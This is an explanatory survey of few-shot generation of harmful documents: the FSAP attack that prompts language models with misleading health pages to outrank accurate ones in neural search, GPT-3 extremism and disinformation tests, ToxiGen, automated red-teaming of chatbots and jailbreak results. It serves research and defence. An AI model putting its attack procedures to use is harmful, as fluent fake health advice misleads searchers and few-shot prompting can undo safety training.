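# Few-shot generation of harmful adversarial documents by language models

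## What does it mean to generate harmful documents from examples?

In few-shot generation of harmful documents, a person prompts a language model with a few misleading documents and a new question, then asks for another document of the same kind. Most of the research on it comes from information retrieval, the study of search, because a false page does little damage until a search system shows it to someone. In that field, an adversarial document is one written or altered to mislead readers and rank high in search results.

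*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, illustrates a shared test for search systems with the question "Should I apply ice to a burn?" According to the medical source they chose, the answer is no. Suppose a search system holds ten accurate pages on the subject, and an attacker adds an eleventh that recommends ice. The new page looks like an ordinary health article, with clean grammar and text that stays on topic, and the system ranks it first for that question. This page is hypothetical, but few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP), a method from 2025, produces real ones by showing a language model a few harmful documents that people wrote.

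### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model continues a text by predicting what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a large model can do many tasks through this prediction alone. The paper used the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task or a style from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

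Few-shot prompting means placing a small number of examples before a request. For example, if a prompt lists "bread: pain", "milk: lait" and "apple: pomme" and then ends with "cheese:", a capable model writes "fromage", even without an instruction to translate into French. A prompt with one example is one-shot, and a prompt with an instruction but no examples is zero-shot. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, which was as many as its prompt could hold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

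It is less clear what the examples contribute. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from them or recognises a pattern it met in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans towards recognition, treating the examples as a way to activate knowledge the model already has. On either account, if the word pairs are replaced with pairs of a query and a misleading article, about [treatment A] and [treatment B], the prompt shows the model what kind of text to produce, even if it contains nothing about burns.

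Models also no longer need examples to do a task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that chat models, after further training on human feedback, respond fairly reliably to a question or instruction alone. Testing whether examples make a harmful document more effective therefore requires comparing it with one that the same model wrote from an instruction without examples.

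### How a search system orders pages

Nearly all large search systems work in two stages, which Xu, Mo and colleagues call "retrieve-then-rerank" in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025). First, a fast, fairly crude method searches the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and picks several hundred or a few thousand candidates. One common choice is BM25, a formula that credits a document for each query word it contains, gives more credit for rare words and less for each further repetition, and corrects for length. Then a slower, more accurate model re-ranks the candidates. The list of candidates can be much smaller. In one example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), BM25 supplies 100 candidates and the re-ranker picks the top ten.

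A neural ranking model, or ranker, is a neural network that does this scoring. Given a query q and a document d, it returns a number s = f(q, d), and the system sorts the documents by s, as *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) sets out. Rankers differ in how the query and the document meet:

- A cross-encoder reads the two together as one text, so that each word of the query can affect how the network treats each word of the document. The rankings are very good, but every pair costs a full run of the network, which is why cross-encoders work on shortlists.
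- A bi-encoder turns the query and the document separately into embeddings, long lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and compares the two lists with a simple operation such as a dot product. The system can compute the document embeddings in advance, so a bi-encoder can search a whole collection.

General-purpose language models now serve as re-rankers too. They do well without special training, but *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) notes that they are slow and need a lot of compute, so a first stage that uses less compute still has to select the documents they re-rank.

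All of these models score relevance, which is different from truth. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes relevant texts as those that are "about" the topic of a request and address the user's need for information. A page that recommends ice for burns is as much about ice and burns as a page that warns against it.

The 2021 track measured the consequences. Clarke and colleagues scored each submitted ranking for its compatibility with two orderings, one of helpful documents and one of harmful documents. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second. One group's plain BM25 ranking scored 0.130 for helpful and 0.123 for harmful. When the group re-ranked BM25 results with a neural model, the helpful score rose to 0.195, but the harmful score also rose, by less, to 0.153. The same group achieved the best results in the track, about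 0.298 for helpful and 0.040 for harmful, with a system that had in effect been given the right answers. People had reworded each question to agree with the correct answer, and a further model had re-ranked the pages by the position they took.

Recent rankers also let false statements through. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a system in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. They gave it both original documents and copies in which a wrong answer of the same type replaced the right one. For the 200 affected questions, the altered passage reached the top five in 85% of cases when ranked by embeddings, 69.5% with a cross-encoder, and 92% with a language model that ordered the whole list. The cross-encoder also lost more of the passages that held the right answer, keeping them in the top five for 76.8% of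 questions, against 89.0% for embeddings and 96.0% for the language model, so its lower figure for altered passages doesn't show that it was better at rejecting false ones. Because the altered passages were near-copies of true ones, the experiment doesn't show whether a newly written false page would outrank an accurate one.

Public search engines are harder to assess. According to Lin and colleagues, Google and Microsoft's Bing both announced in 2019 that they had added models of this family to web search. *Online Health Search Via Multidimensional Information Quality Assessment* finds that search engines still rank mainly by relevance, and that those that try to counter misinformation do not explain how. Web engines can also use signals from outside the text, such as the number of links to a page, so a laboratory ranker that uses only text may well be easier to fool.

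### What the attacker can see

*Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on search models by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows which small changes to a text would raise the text's score fastest. The attacker starts with a copy of a document, computes the gradient, changes the wording accordingly, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't see its weights or gradients. Many black-box attackers therefore query the target many times, train a substitute model to imitate its rankings, and use the substitute's gradient to build an attack, hoping it will also work on the target.

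Gradient attacks can be powerful where they apply. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), planting up to 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, gave a success rate above 50% even against the retrievers that were harder to attack. But these attacks are slow and transfer poorly. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) cut the time to generate one document from four hours to 15 minutes, and found that the method still performed poorly in a black-box setting.

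Generating harmful documents from examples uses no gradients. It requires black-box access to the language model that writes the documents, which an ordinary paid interface provides, but no access to the internals of the ranker that will later sort them.

### Three ways to obtain an adversarial document

An attacker can edit an existing document. Web spammers did this for years by stuffing pages with keywords, until search engines began to detect it. Later attacks swap a few words for synonyms or add short passages. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) inserts text that blends into a document, and it moved almost 96% of its target documents from ranks 51–100 into the top ten. It did so with black-box access and no substitute model, so working without gradients does not by itself distinguish generation from editing. A language model can also do the editing, by paraphrasing a harmful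 page or reversing the claims of an accurate one.

Liu and colleagues express the aim of an editing attack as a sum to maximise:

(K − rank of the edited document) + λ × (similarity to the original)

Here K is the number of top results that matter, such as ten, and λ is the weight the attacker puts on staying close to the original. The second term keeps the change inconspicuous and also limits what the attacker can make the document say.

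Another way is to use a handcrafted template or instruction. The attacker writes it once, with slots for [QUERY] and [FALSE POSITION], and fills them in for each target. This is zero-shot prompting, because the model gets a description of the document but no examples, so it has to choose the form itself.

The attacker can also have the model generate a new document from examples. The prompt then contains a small number k of harmful query-document pairs, called the support set, followed by the new query. There is no original for the new text to resemble, so the similarity term in the sum above does not apply, and researchers have to judge the output by other tests. The attacker must first find some harmful documents, but this is rarely difficult on the open web. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the TREC tests, had assessors judge pages for 35 of the 2021 questions, and they found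 harmful pages for all but three.

Whatever the method, the attacker wants a document that is fluent, conveys a false message and ranks high in search results. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others. Keyword stuffing can raise a document's rank but make the text less fluent. A language model writes fluently almost by default, but it may refuse the request or revert to the correct advice. A persuasive false document that ranks low will mislead few people, because most users look only at the top results.

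### What "harmful" covers

In this research, a document is "harmful" if it encourages a treatment that does not help or discourages one that does. This narrow definition comes from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, whose guidelines give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps with croup, a childhood infection of the airway. In that example, a page that warns parents against using the drug is harmful.

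The label comes from comparing each page's advice with a fixed answer. For each question, the organisers decided whether the treatment was helpful or unhelpful, based on a source they considered credible. Assessors, who were told not to consult this answer, recorded how useful and credible each page was and whether it supported the treatment. The organisers then marked a page as incorrect if its advice contradicted their answer. On the resulting preference scale, a useless page scores 0 and an incorrect page scores below 0, down to −3 for one that is useful, wrong and highly credible.

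Health is a natural topic for studying the problem because searchers already encounter many errors even without an attacker. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites a comparison in which conventional search engines answered 50% to 70% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, against about 80% for language models. "Harmful" could also describe fraud, abuse or political falsehoods, but most of the evidence on ranking covers only health misinformation. That evidence also rests on few questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), which reuses the FSAP documents to test chatbots, keeps only questions with at least one helpful and one harmful page, which leaves 22 from the 2020 track and 27 from 2021.

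## How was harmful text generated from examples before 2025?

Researchers began prompting language models with harmful examples in 2020, the year OpenAI introduced GPT-3. They first wanted to know whether extremists and propagandists could use the model. Later teams used the same technique to produce training data for hate-speech detectors and to write questions that reveal faults in chatbots.

### Extremist text and disinformation from GPT-3

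McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3 for a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. A year earlier, the centre's researchers had studied the previous model, GPT-2. They had to train it on full-length manifestos for 10 to 12 hours to make it imitate the manifestos of mass shooters, and afterwards it wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a prompt containing a few tweets, paragraphs, forum posts or emails.

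To isolate the effect of the examples, the researchers first asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, without giving any. The model's answers were neutral and mostly accurate. It answered, for example, that there was no evidence that the theory's anonymous author was a military intelligence official. When the researchers put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, the model answered as a believer would and confirmed the claim. In another test, they supplied a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, which GPT-3 continued in several voices.

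The centre's own analysts assessed the results. They published the first or second output for each prompt, to avoid picking the best ones. These outputs are good evidence that GPT-3 could write such text, but they don't show how often the model succeeded or whether the text would have persuaded anyone.

Some developers have since made their models much harder to use in this way. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test of hate-speech generation and added newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They sent each model 1,836 prompts, two-thirds of which included a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals. GPT-4 had written 312 hateful texts in the original test and wrote none in the repeat. Two newer OpenAI models also wrote none, but Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, wrote 1,253. The prompts gave instructions rather than examples,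 and they used old jailbreaks that no longer worked on GPT-4, so these results don't show that the same models would refuse a few-shot prompt.

In *Truth, Lies and Automation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. For short messages on a theme such as climate change denial, they gave GPT-3 a set of tweets and it wrote more. It excelled at this with little human help. For longer articles they gave it only a headline, and the results were less consistent. CSET's classifier recognised the style of the New York Times in only 52% of the articles GPT-3 wrote from that newspaper's headlines.

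In one task, survey respondents from the public read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected, and the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This result reflects both the model's writing and the human selection. The report concluded that GPT-3 would help the people who run disinformation campaigns but would not replace all of them. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers thought no existing system could do all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election.

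The biggest change since then is the drop in cost. In 2021 GPT-3 was not open to the public, and CSET discussed whether foreign governments could find the computing power to train and run a model like it. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write hate speech for research. Each of the downloadable models answered 155,380 prompts in three to nine hours on a single graphics processor. The generation cost about $120 in fees and took about 40 hours of processor time.

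### ToxiGen and the first large training set

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used harmful examples to improve toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive text. These classifiers tended to flag any mention of a minority, because most sentences in their training data that mentioned one were hateful. They also missed hostile sentences that contained no slurs. The researchers wanted a large dataset with equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each of 13 groups, but there was too little suitable human writing to fill it.

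ToxiGen started with a small number of real sentences for each minority group, taking the benign ones from blogs and news articles and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. It gave some of these to GPT-3 and added the best responses, selected by hand, to the collection, repeating this until each set had 20 to 50 sentences. For each new statement, it drew five sentences at random from one set, arranged them as a list and had GPT-3 write the next item.

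The finished dataset has 274,186 statements, averaging 90 characters, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. For about 14,000 of them, the researchers also used a toxicity classifier's scores to steer GPT-3's choice of words towards sentences the classifier would misjudge. This gave them harder cases for training and testing.

Three people rated each of 792 machine-written statements, and for 90.5% of the statements, at least two of the three thought a human had written them. Because the set included no human-written statements, it is unclear how often the same raters would have recognised one, and a single short sentence gives few clues about who wrote it.

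The ratings also showed how often the generated statements matched their examples in toxicity. The dataset gives each statement the label of its examples, so a statement generated from toxic examples counts as toxic. Raters checked a further 8,960 statements. Only 57.9% of the statements GPT-3 generated from five toxic examples without steering were actually toxic, while 90.0% of those generated from benign examples were non-toxic.

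Even with these errors, the data improved classifiers. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on ToxiGen raised the AUC of a classifier called HateBERT from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on three sets of human-written text. HateBERT gained much more on ToxiGen's own test set, going from 0.57 to 0.96. A second classifier gained between 0.05 and 0.09 on the human-written sets.

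Researchers still use the dataset, for example as a test set in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026). In the more recent *PersonaHate*, raters mistook a smaller share of the generated texts, 59.0%, for human writing. They rated the naturalness of these texts 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for real posts. The two studies used different texts and raters, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that models have become worse at imitating people.

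### Questions that provoke a chatbot

The text that a model generates from examples can also be a question that draws a bad answer from another model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a DeepMind chatbot this way. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In their set-up, one language model wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

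- In zero-shot generation, the model received a one-line heading for a list of questions and wrote 500,000 of them.
- In few-shot generation, it received the same heading and five of those questions, with a preference for ones that had drawn offensive replies.
- In supervised learning, the researchers trained the model further on the questions that had succeeded.
- In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model during training for drawing offensive replies, and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier writing.

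For comparison, the study also used questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project. Self-BLEU, in the last column, measures how much wording the questions share, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
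| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

Few-shot generation doubled the zero-shot success rate with almost no loss of variety and required no training. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty was far more effective, but it converged on one type of question. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

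A further experiment suggests why the examples helped. The chance that a question entered the prompt as an example was proportional to

e^(r/T)

where r is the classifier's score for the reply it had drawn, from 0 to 1, and T is a setting that the researchers chose. At T = 1, a question with the highest possible score is only 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with the lowest. At T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. With a smaller question-writing model, the rate of offensive replies was 4.3% without examples, 5.4% at T = 1, 9.8% at T = 0.1 and 13.4% at T = 0.001. Having examples made little difference, and choosing them well made much more. Part of the gain came from cruder questions, however, since the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% at T = 1 to 36.1% at T = 0.001.

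The model had also written all of its own examples, so using the technique does not necessarily require human-written ones.

Later work has developed both the few-shot and the reinforcement-learning approaches. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that replaces the examples in the prompt as new classifier scores come in, but its own experiments are on reinforcement learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning.

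### How well do classifiers trained on generated text work?

The recent dataset most similar to ToxiGen is in Portuguese. *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2025) started with 160 human-written sentences about Black people and women, half of them toxic. It showed some of these to GPT-4o mini, along with instructions on the kind of argument to make, and the model wrote 10,790 sentences about nine groups. Paraphrasing brought the total to 31,589 sentences, which supplied the examples for another round of few-shot generation. The final dataset, with some neutral sentences added, has 53,274 sentences.

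The labels were much more accurate than ToxiGen's. Three annotators labelled 5,208 of the sentences without seeing the automatic labels, and disagreed with only about 6% of the automatic toxicity labels. But the sentences still didn't resemble what people post on social media. Classifiers trained on the dataset did badly on social-media posts, and vice versa, which the paper calls a "catastrophic, mutual generalization failure".

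Zhang and colleagues had more success with a different kind of prompt, which describes an imagined speaker and contains no example texts. They trained a fairly small classifier only on the generated data and measured its F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses hateful text or flags harmless text. The classifier scored 88.9 on a machine-written benchmark and 71.3, 78.8 and 70.9 on three human-written ones. An existing detector, trained on 13 hate-speech datasets, scored 71.7, 90.8 and 68.8 on those three. The generated data was therefore about as good as the older data on the first and third human-written benchmarks and clearly worse on the second.

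Lack of variety seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite rude text politely. Models trained on synthetic insults performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written ones, because the generated text reused a small set of insults. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. Steering produced better training data than prompting in only 41 of 136 configurations. It worked best at moderate strength, because stronger steering made the text more harmful but also less coherent and less varied.

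Generated text is more useful when real data is scarce. *ToxiGAN* (2026) finds that synthetic samples can then be as effective as real annotated ones. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) improved classifiers on two benchmarks by adding generated text to an existing dataset. Generated text may also be only a small part of the training data. In *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, synthetic prompts make up 4.9% of the 26,248 training texts. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses seed examples to generate pairs of harmful and harmless texts with similar topics and structure, so that a classifier can't tell them apart by topic alone.

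### One technique for attackers and defenders

Hartvigsen and colleagues published their 26,000 prompts along with the dataset. They acknowledged that others could use the method to spread hate speech, and argued that ignoring this possibility would not make it go away. Some later teams have been more cautious. Becker and colleagues restrict access to their data, and *Baszta* asks users to treat its data as sensitive. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, notes an ethical argument for generating such text, which is that it reduces the need to collect sensitive material from real life.

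Attackers and defenders need different things from few-shot generation. An attacker can generate a hundred texts and keep only the best one, much as people selected GPT-3's messages in the CSET survey experiment. A defender needs thousands of varied, correctly labelled texts, including harmless ones for contrast. If four in ten outputs from toxic examples turn out not to be toxic, as in ToxiGen, this wastes a few seconds of an attacker's time but gives a defender a faulty training set. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adds that generated data can pass a model's biases on to the classifier.

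Generated text lets defenders train models on new topics of hate without waiting for enough real posts to collect and label. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled samples on six recent topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training on these samples raised one model's F1 on a benchmark of the same topics from 61.0 to 76.7.

However, almost all of this data consists of short hostile statements, and the classifiers learn to recognise hostility. They are unlikely to catch the kind of document that FSAP produces, such as a fluent article that recommends ice for burns, because it contains no hostile language.

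## How does the attack work, and why do a few examples suffice?

Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, describe FSAP, a procedure with four steps:

1. Collect a few harmful documents that people wrote, each with the search query it answers wrongly.
2. Put every pair into the same simple layout, the query followed by its document, and join the pairs into one text.
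3. Add the target query.
4. Have a language model write the document that comes next.

Collecting the examples is the only step that takes judgement, and the TREC assessors had already done that work. Bigdeli and colleagues took at most ten pages per topic, all of which assessors had judged credible but incorrect. From the 2020 track they took pages that were also marked relevant, and from 2021 they took pages with the two lowest scores, −3 and −2.

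In the main experiments, the prompt held up to three examples, and the researchers generated one new document for every helpful document in the pool. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* reports 193 generated documents per variant for the 2020 topics and 229 for 2021, or eight to nine per topic.

### The procedure in symbols

The support set is a list of k pairs, where each d is a harmful document for the query q beside it:

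S⁻ = {(q₁, d₁), (q₂, d₂), …, (q_k, d_k)}

The prompt function turns this list into text. Format is the fixed layout for a pair, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end:

P = Format(q₁, d₁) ⊕ Format(q₂, d₂) ⊕ … ⊕ Format(q_k, d_k)

The model M then receives P and the target query q, and writes the adversarial document d̃:

d̃ ~ M(P, q)

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from". A language model picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a different document each time.

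The attacker wants the ranker R to score the new document above every helpful one. If D⁺ is the set of helpful documents for the query, the goal is

R(q, d̃) > max R(q, d), over all d in D⁺

Suppose the best helpful page about ice and burns scores 0.83. A generated page that scores 0.85 meets the goal, and one that scores 0.82 fails, even if it outranks all the other helpful pages. Bigdeli and colleagues also define the probability that an attempt succeeds, which they call a loss even though the attacker wants it to be high.

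The results use an easier standard, the Mean Help-Defeat Rate (MHDR), the average share of helpful documents that an adversarial document outranks. An adversarial document that always outranks nine of ten helpful documents but never the tenth has an MHDR of 90%, even though it never meets the formal goal.

FSAP aims to produce documents that rank high, but it doesn't use the ranker to produce them. The language model writes each document in one attempt and receives no score. Nothing in FSAP searches for a ranker's weak points, so if the documents do rank high, the reason must be how language models already write or what the examples show them. The formula also has no term for an instruction or for the false position. The paper elsewhere describes the attacker as instructing the model, so the formula may leave out part of the prompt.

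### Examples from the same query, or from others

FSAP-IntraQ uses example documents about the target query. To attack the question about burns, the attacker needs pages that already recommend ice. These pages give the model the false claim, the usual arguments for it and the vocabulary of the topic. Bigdeli and colleagues expect the model to also pick up rhetorical habits, such as sensationalism or pseudoscientific framing.

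This variant can only multiply existing misinformation, which may be scarce. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* lists 121 harmful pages for 2020 and 175 for 2021, averages of 5.5 and 6.5 per topic. Some topics had fewer than three.

FSAP-InterQ takes its examples from other queries. The attacker can show the model pages about [treatment A], [treatment B] and [treatment C], then target a question about [treatment D], even if nobody has published anything false about it yet. It is more general because the same small set of examples works for any number of targets.

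The model has to work out more with FSAP-InterQ, because no page in the prompt mentions the target topic. It has to supply the content from its own knowledge and know which answer is wrong in order to argue for it. Bigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that the text may drift slightly off topic. GPT-4o checked the position each document took on the 2021 topics and found the intended one less often with FSAP-InterQ than with FSAP-IntraQ.

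The other queries were also more closely related to the target than the paper's word "unrelated" suggests. They were all health questions, and all 46 topics in the 2020 track concerned treatments for COVID-19. The examples for a 2020 target probably came from the same track, so they were probably about the same disease. The experiments therefore show that the method carries over from one treatment to another, and probably between medical conditions, but they don't show that false health pages would help a model write false pages about finance or elections.

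### In-context learning as inference

Bigdeli and colleagues offer a brief theoretical explanation for why pages about other treatments would help. They suggest that the prompt acts as a "contextual prior" over what the model writes, an idea they take from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

The sentences of a document share a subject, a genre and a purpose, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden common factor a concept. A short biography, for example, often moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer from the earlier words that the text is a biography. Every training document gives the model practice at this kind of inference. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the pattern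 in the same way and write "Polish".

In symbols, with a sum over all the concepts the model has learned:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The model averages over every kind of text it knows, giving more weight to the kinds that the prompt makes probable. Each further example moves more of the weight to the concept that the examples share. Under Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of that concept by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the example is under that concept than under the alternatives.

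An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model asked for a health article starts with a 1% probability on the harmful type, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example in the prompt is 20 times likelier under the harmful type than under any other. One example raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. Two raise them to 400 to 99, or 80%. Three raise them to 8,000 to 99, or 99%, so a fourth would add almost nothing.

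In this account, the prior is what the model learned in training, and the examples are evidence that updates it. Bigdeli and colleagues' phrase "contextual prior" therefore fits best if it refers to the model's state after processing the examples but before processing the target query.

### When the inference should work

Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a word at each one. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as good as any could be, provided that

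Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

for every rival concept θ. The left side adds up, over the words j of one example, how well each word distinguishes the true concept θ* from the rival. The right side is the noise from the joins between examples, since ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". A longer example adds terms on the left and leaves the right side unchanged. An example in FSAP is a whole web page, so by this reasoning a few should be plenty.

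Under the simple version of the theory, one example should be enough. If every word of a 500-word page were 2% more likely under the harmful type, the whole page would be about 20,000 times more likely (1.02⁵⁰⁰), and a single example would raise the probability of that type from 1% to over 99%. Yet FSAP improved with more than one example. One reason may be that the words on a page aren't independent evidence, as this calculation assumes.

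Another may be that a single page fits many concepts. A misleading page about [treatment A] is also a page about [treatment A], a health article, and a page that recommends something. Examples from several queries rule out the concepts they don't share, but some ambiguity can remain no matter how many examples there are. If all the examples promote useless treatments, they fit both "pages that promote a treatment" and "pages that give the wrong answer". These two concepts lead to the same document for ice on burns but to opposite documents for dexamethasone and croup, where the harmful page argues against a treatment that works. Separate results for treatments that help and treatments that don't could have shown which concept the models inferred, but Bigdeli and colleagues do not report them.

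To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with five concepts and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text. On this account, examples select a kind of document that the model learned in training. FSAP can work this way because misleading health articles are common on the web.

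In the experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. In some settings, the model was also less accurate with a few examples than with none, though accuracy could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspected that the prompt's unfamiliar layout caused the initial drop.

### Do real models behave this way?

Xie and colleagues assumed a model that reproduces its training text perfectly and has had no later training to follow instructions or behave safely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar theory on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain statement, with the answers that a particular character would give. Three of the five characters were psychopathic, Machiavellian and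 narcissistic. As the examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, which gives an S-shaped curve. The researchers described it with the formula

log odds of the character = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The setting α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. On held-out data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula here omits a term for activation steering, which shifted the curve in the same experiments.

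The earlier calculation multiplied the odds by 20 for every example, which corresponds to α = 0. The table shows it again next to a version with α = 0.5, which is also an invented value.

| Examples | Every example counts fully (α = 0) | Later examples count for less (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 41% |
| 3 | 99% | 64% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |

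Other values of α would move the plateau almost anywhere. The right-hand column is therefore not evidence for the theory, even though it looks more like the results for FSAP, which improved up to about five examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that a Bayesian formula predicted the effect of additional examples as accurately as existing formulas. It also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. In Bayesian terms, safety training may lower the starting odds of a harmful concept without removing the concept, so enough examples can still outweigh the lower odds.

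Other tests count against the theory if it means that models literally follow Bayes' rule. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner that extends the data with its own predictions has learned nothing new, so those predictions should not drift on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this and found that language models passed on short sequences but drifted on longer ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, cite further evidence that models weight an example by its position in the prompt. In their own experiments, models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating probabilities they had stated, and did far better once they could reason at length and run code. However, stating probabilities is a different task from the silent weighting that Xie and colleagues describe, and a model could do well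 at one but not the other.

There is also a logical objection in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. A Bayesian predictor would reach the lowest possible error in Xie and colleagues' setting, but a model that reaches the same error need not work the same way. The article adds Ferenc Huszár's criticism that the task in the theory is more like completing a sequence than classifying inputs. His criticism matters less for FSAP, which asks a model to continue a sequence of documents.

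A simpler explanation is that models copy recent text. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) treats the choice between copying and belief updating as the central question about in-context learning. Copying could explain the layout and stock phrases of an FSAP-InterQ document, but hardly its claims about a treatment that no example mentions. The Bayesian account seems to describe well how behaviour shifts on average as examples accumulate, but it is much less certain that it describes what happens inside the model.

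### Which parts of an example matter?

An example in FSAP contains a query, a document and a layout, and it also shows how the document relates to the query, which the document answers wrongly. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated these kinds of information for simpler tasks. They tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt.

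Their most surprising experiment replaced the correct label of every example with a random one. A review that praised a film might carry the label "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, and stayed well above the accuracy without examples. Other changes did more damage:

- Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere usually cost 3 to 16 points.
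- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly.
- Removing either the texts or the labels, so that the examples were no longer pairs, brought performance close to the level without examples, or below it.

In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Xie and Min argue that the two lines of work fit together. The texts, the possible labels, the layout and the link between text and label all give evidence about the concept. Random labels remove only the evidence from that link. An instruction gives more direct evidence because it names the task.

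If the same holds for documents, the examples in FSAP may help mainly by showing what a credible health page looks like and where it belongs in the prompt, and their falsehood might contribute little to the ranking. Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple choice, and left open whether the results extend to writing. Bigdeli and colleagues still cite both this study and Brown and colleagues to support the claim that examples from a single task improve the quality of generated text.

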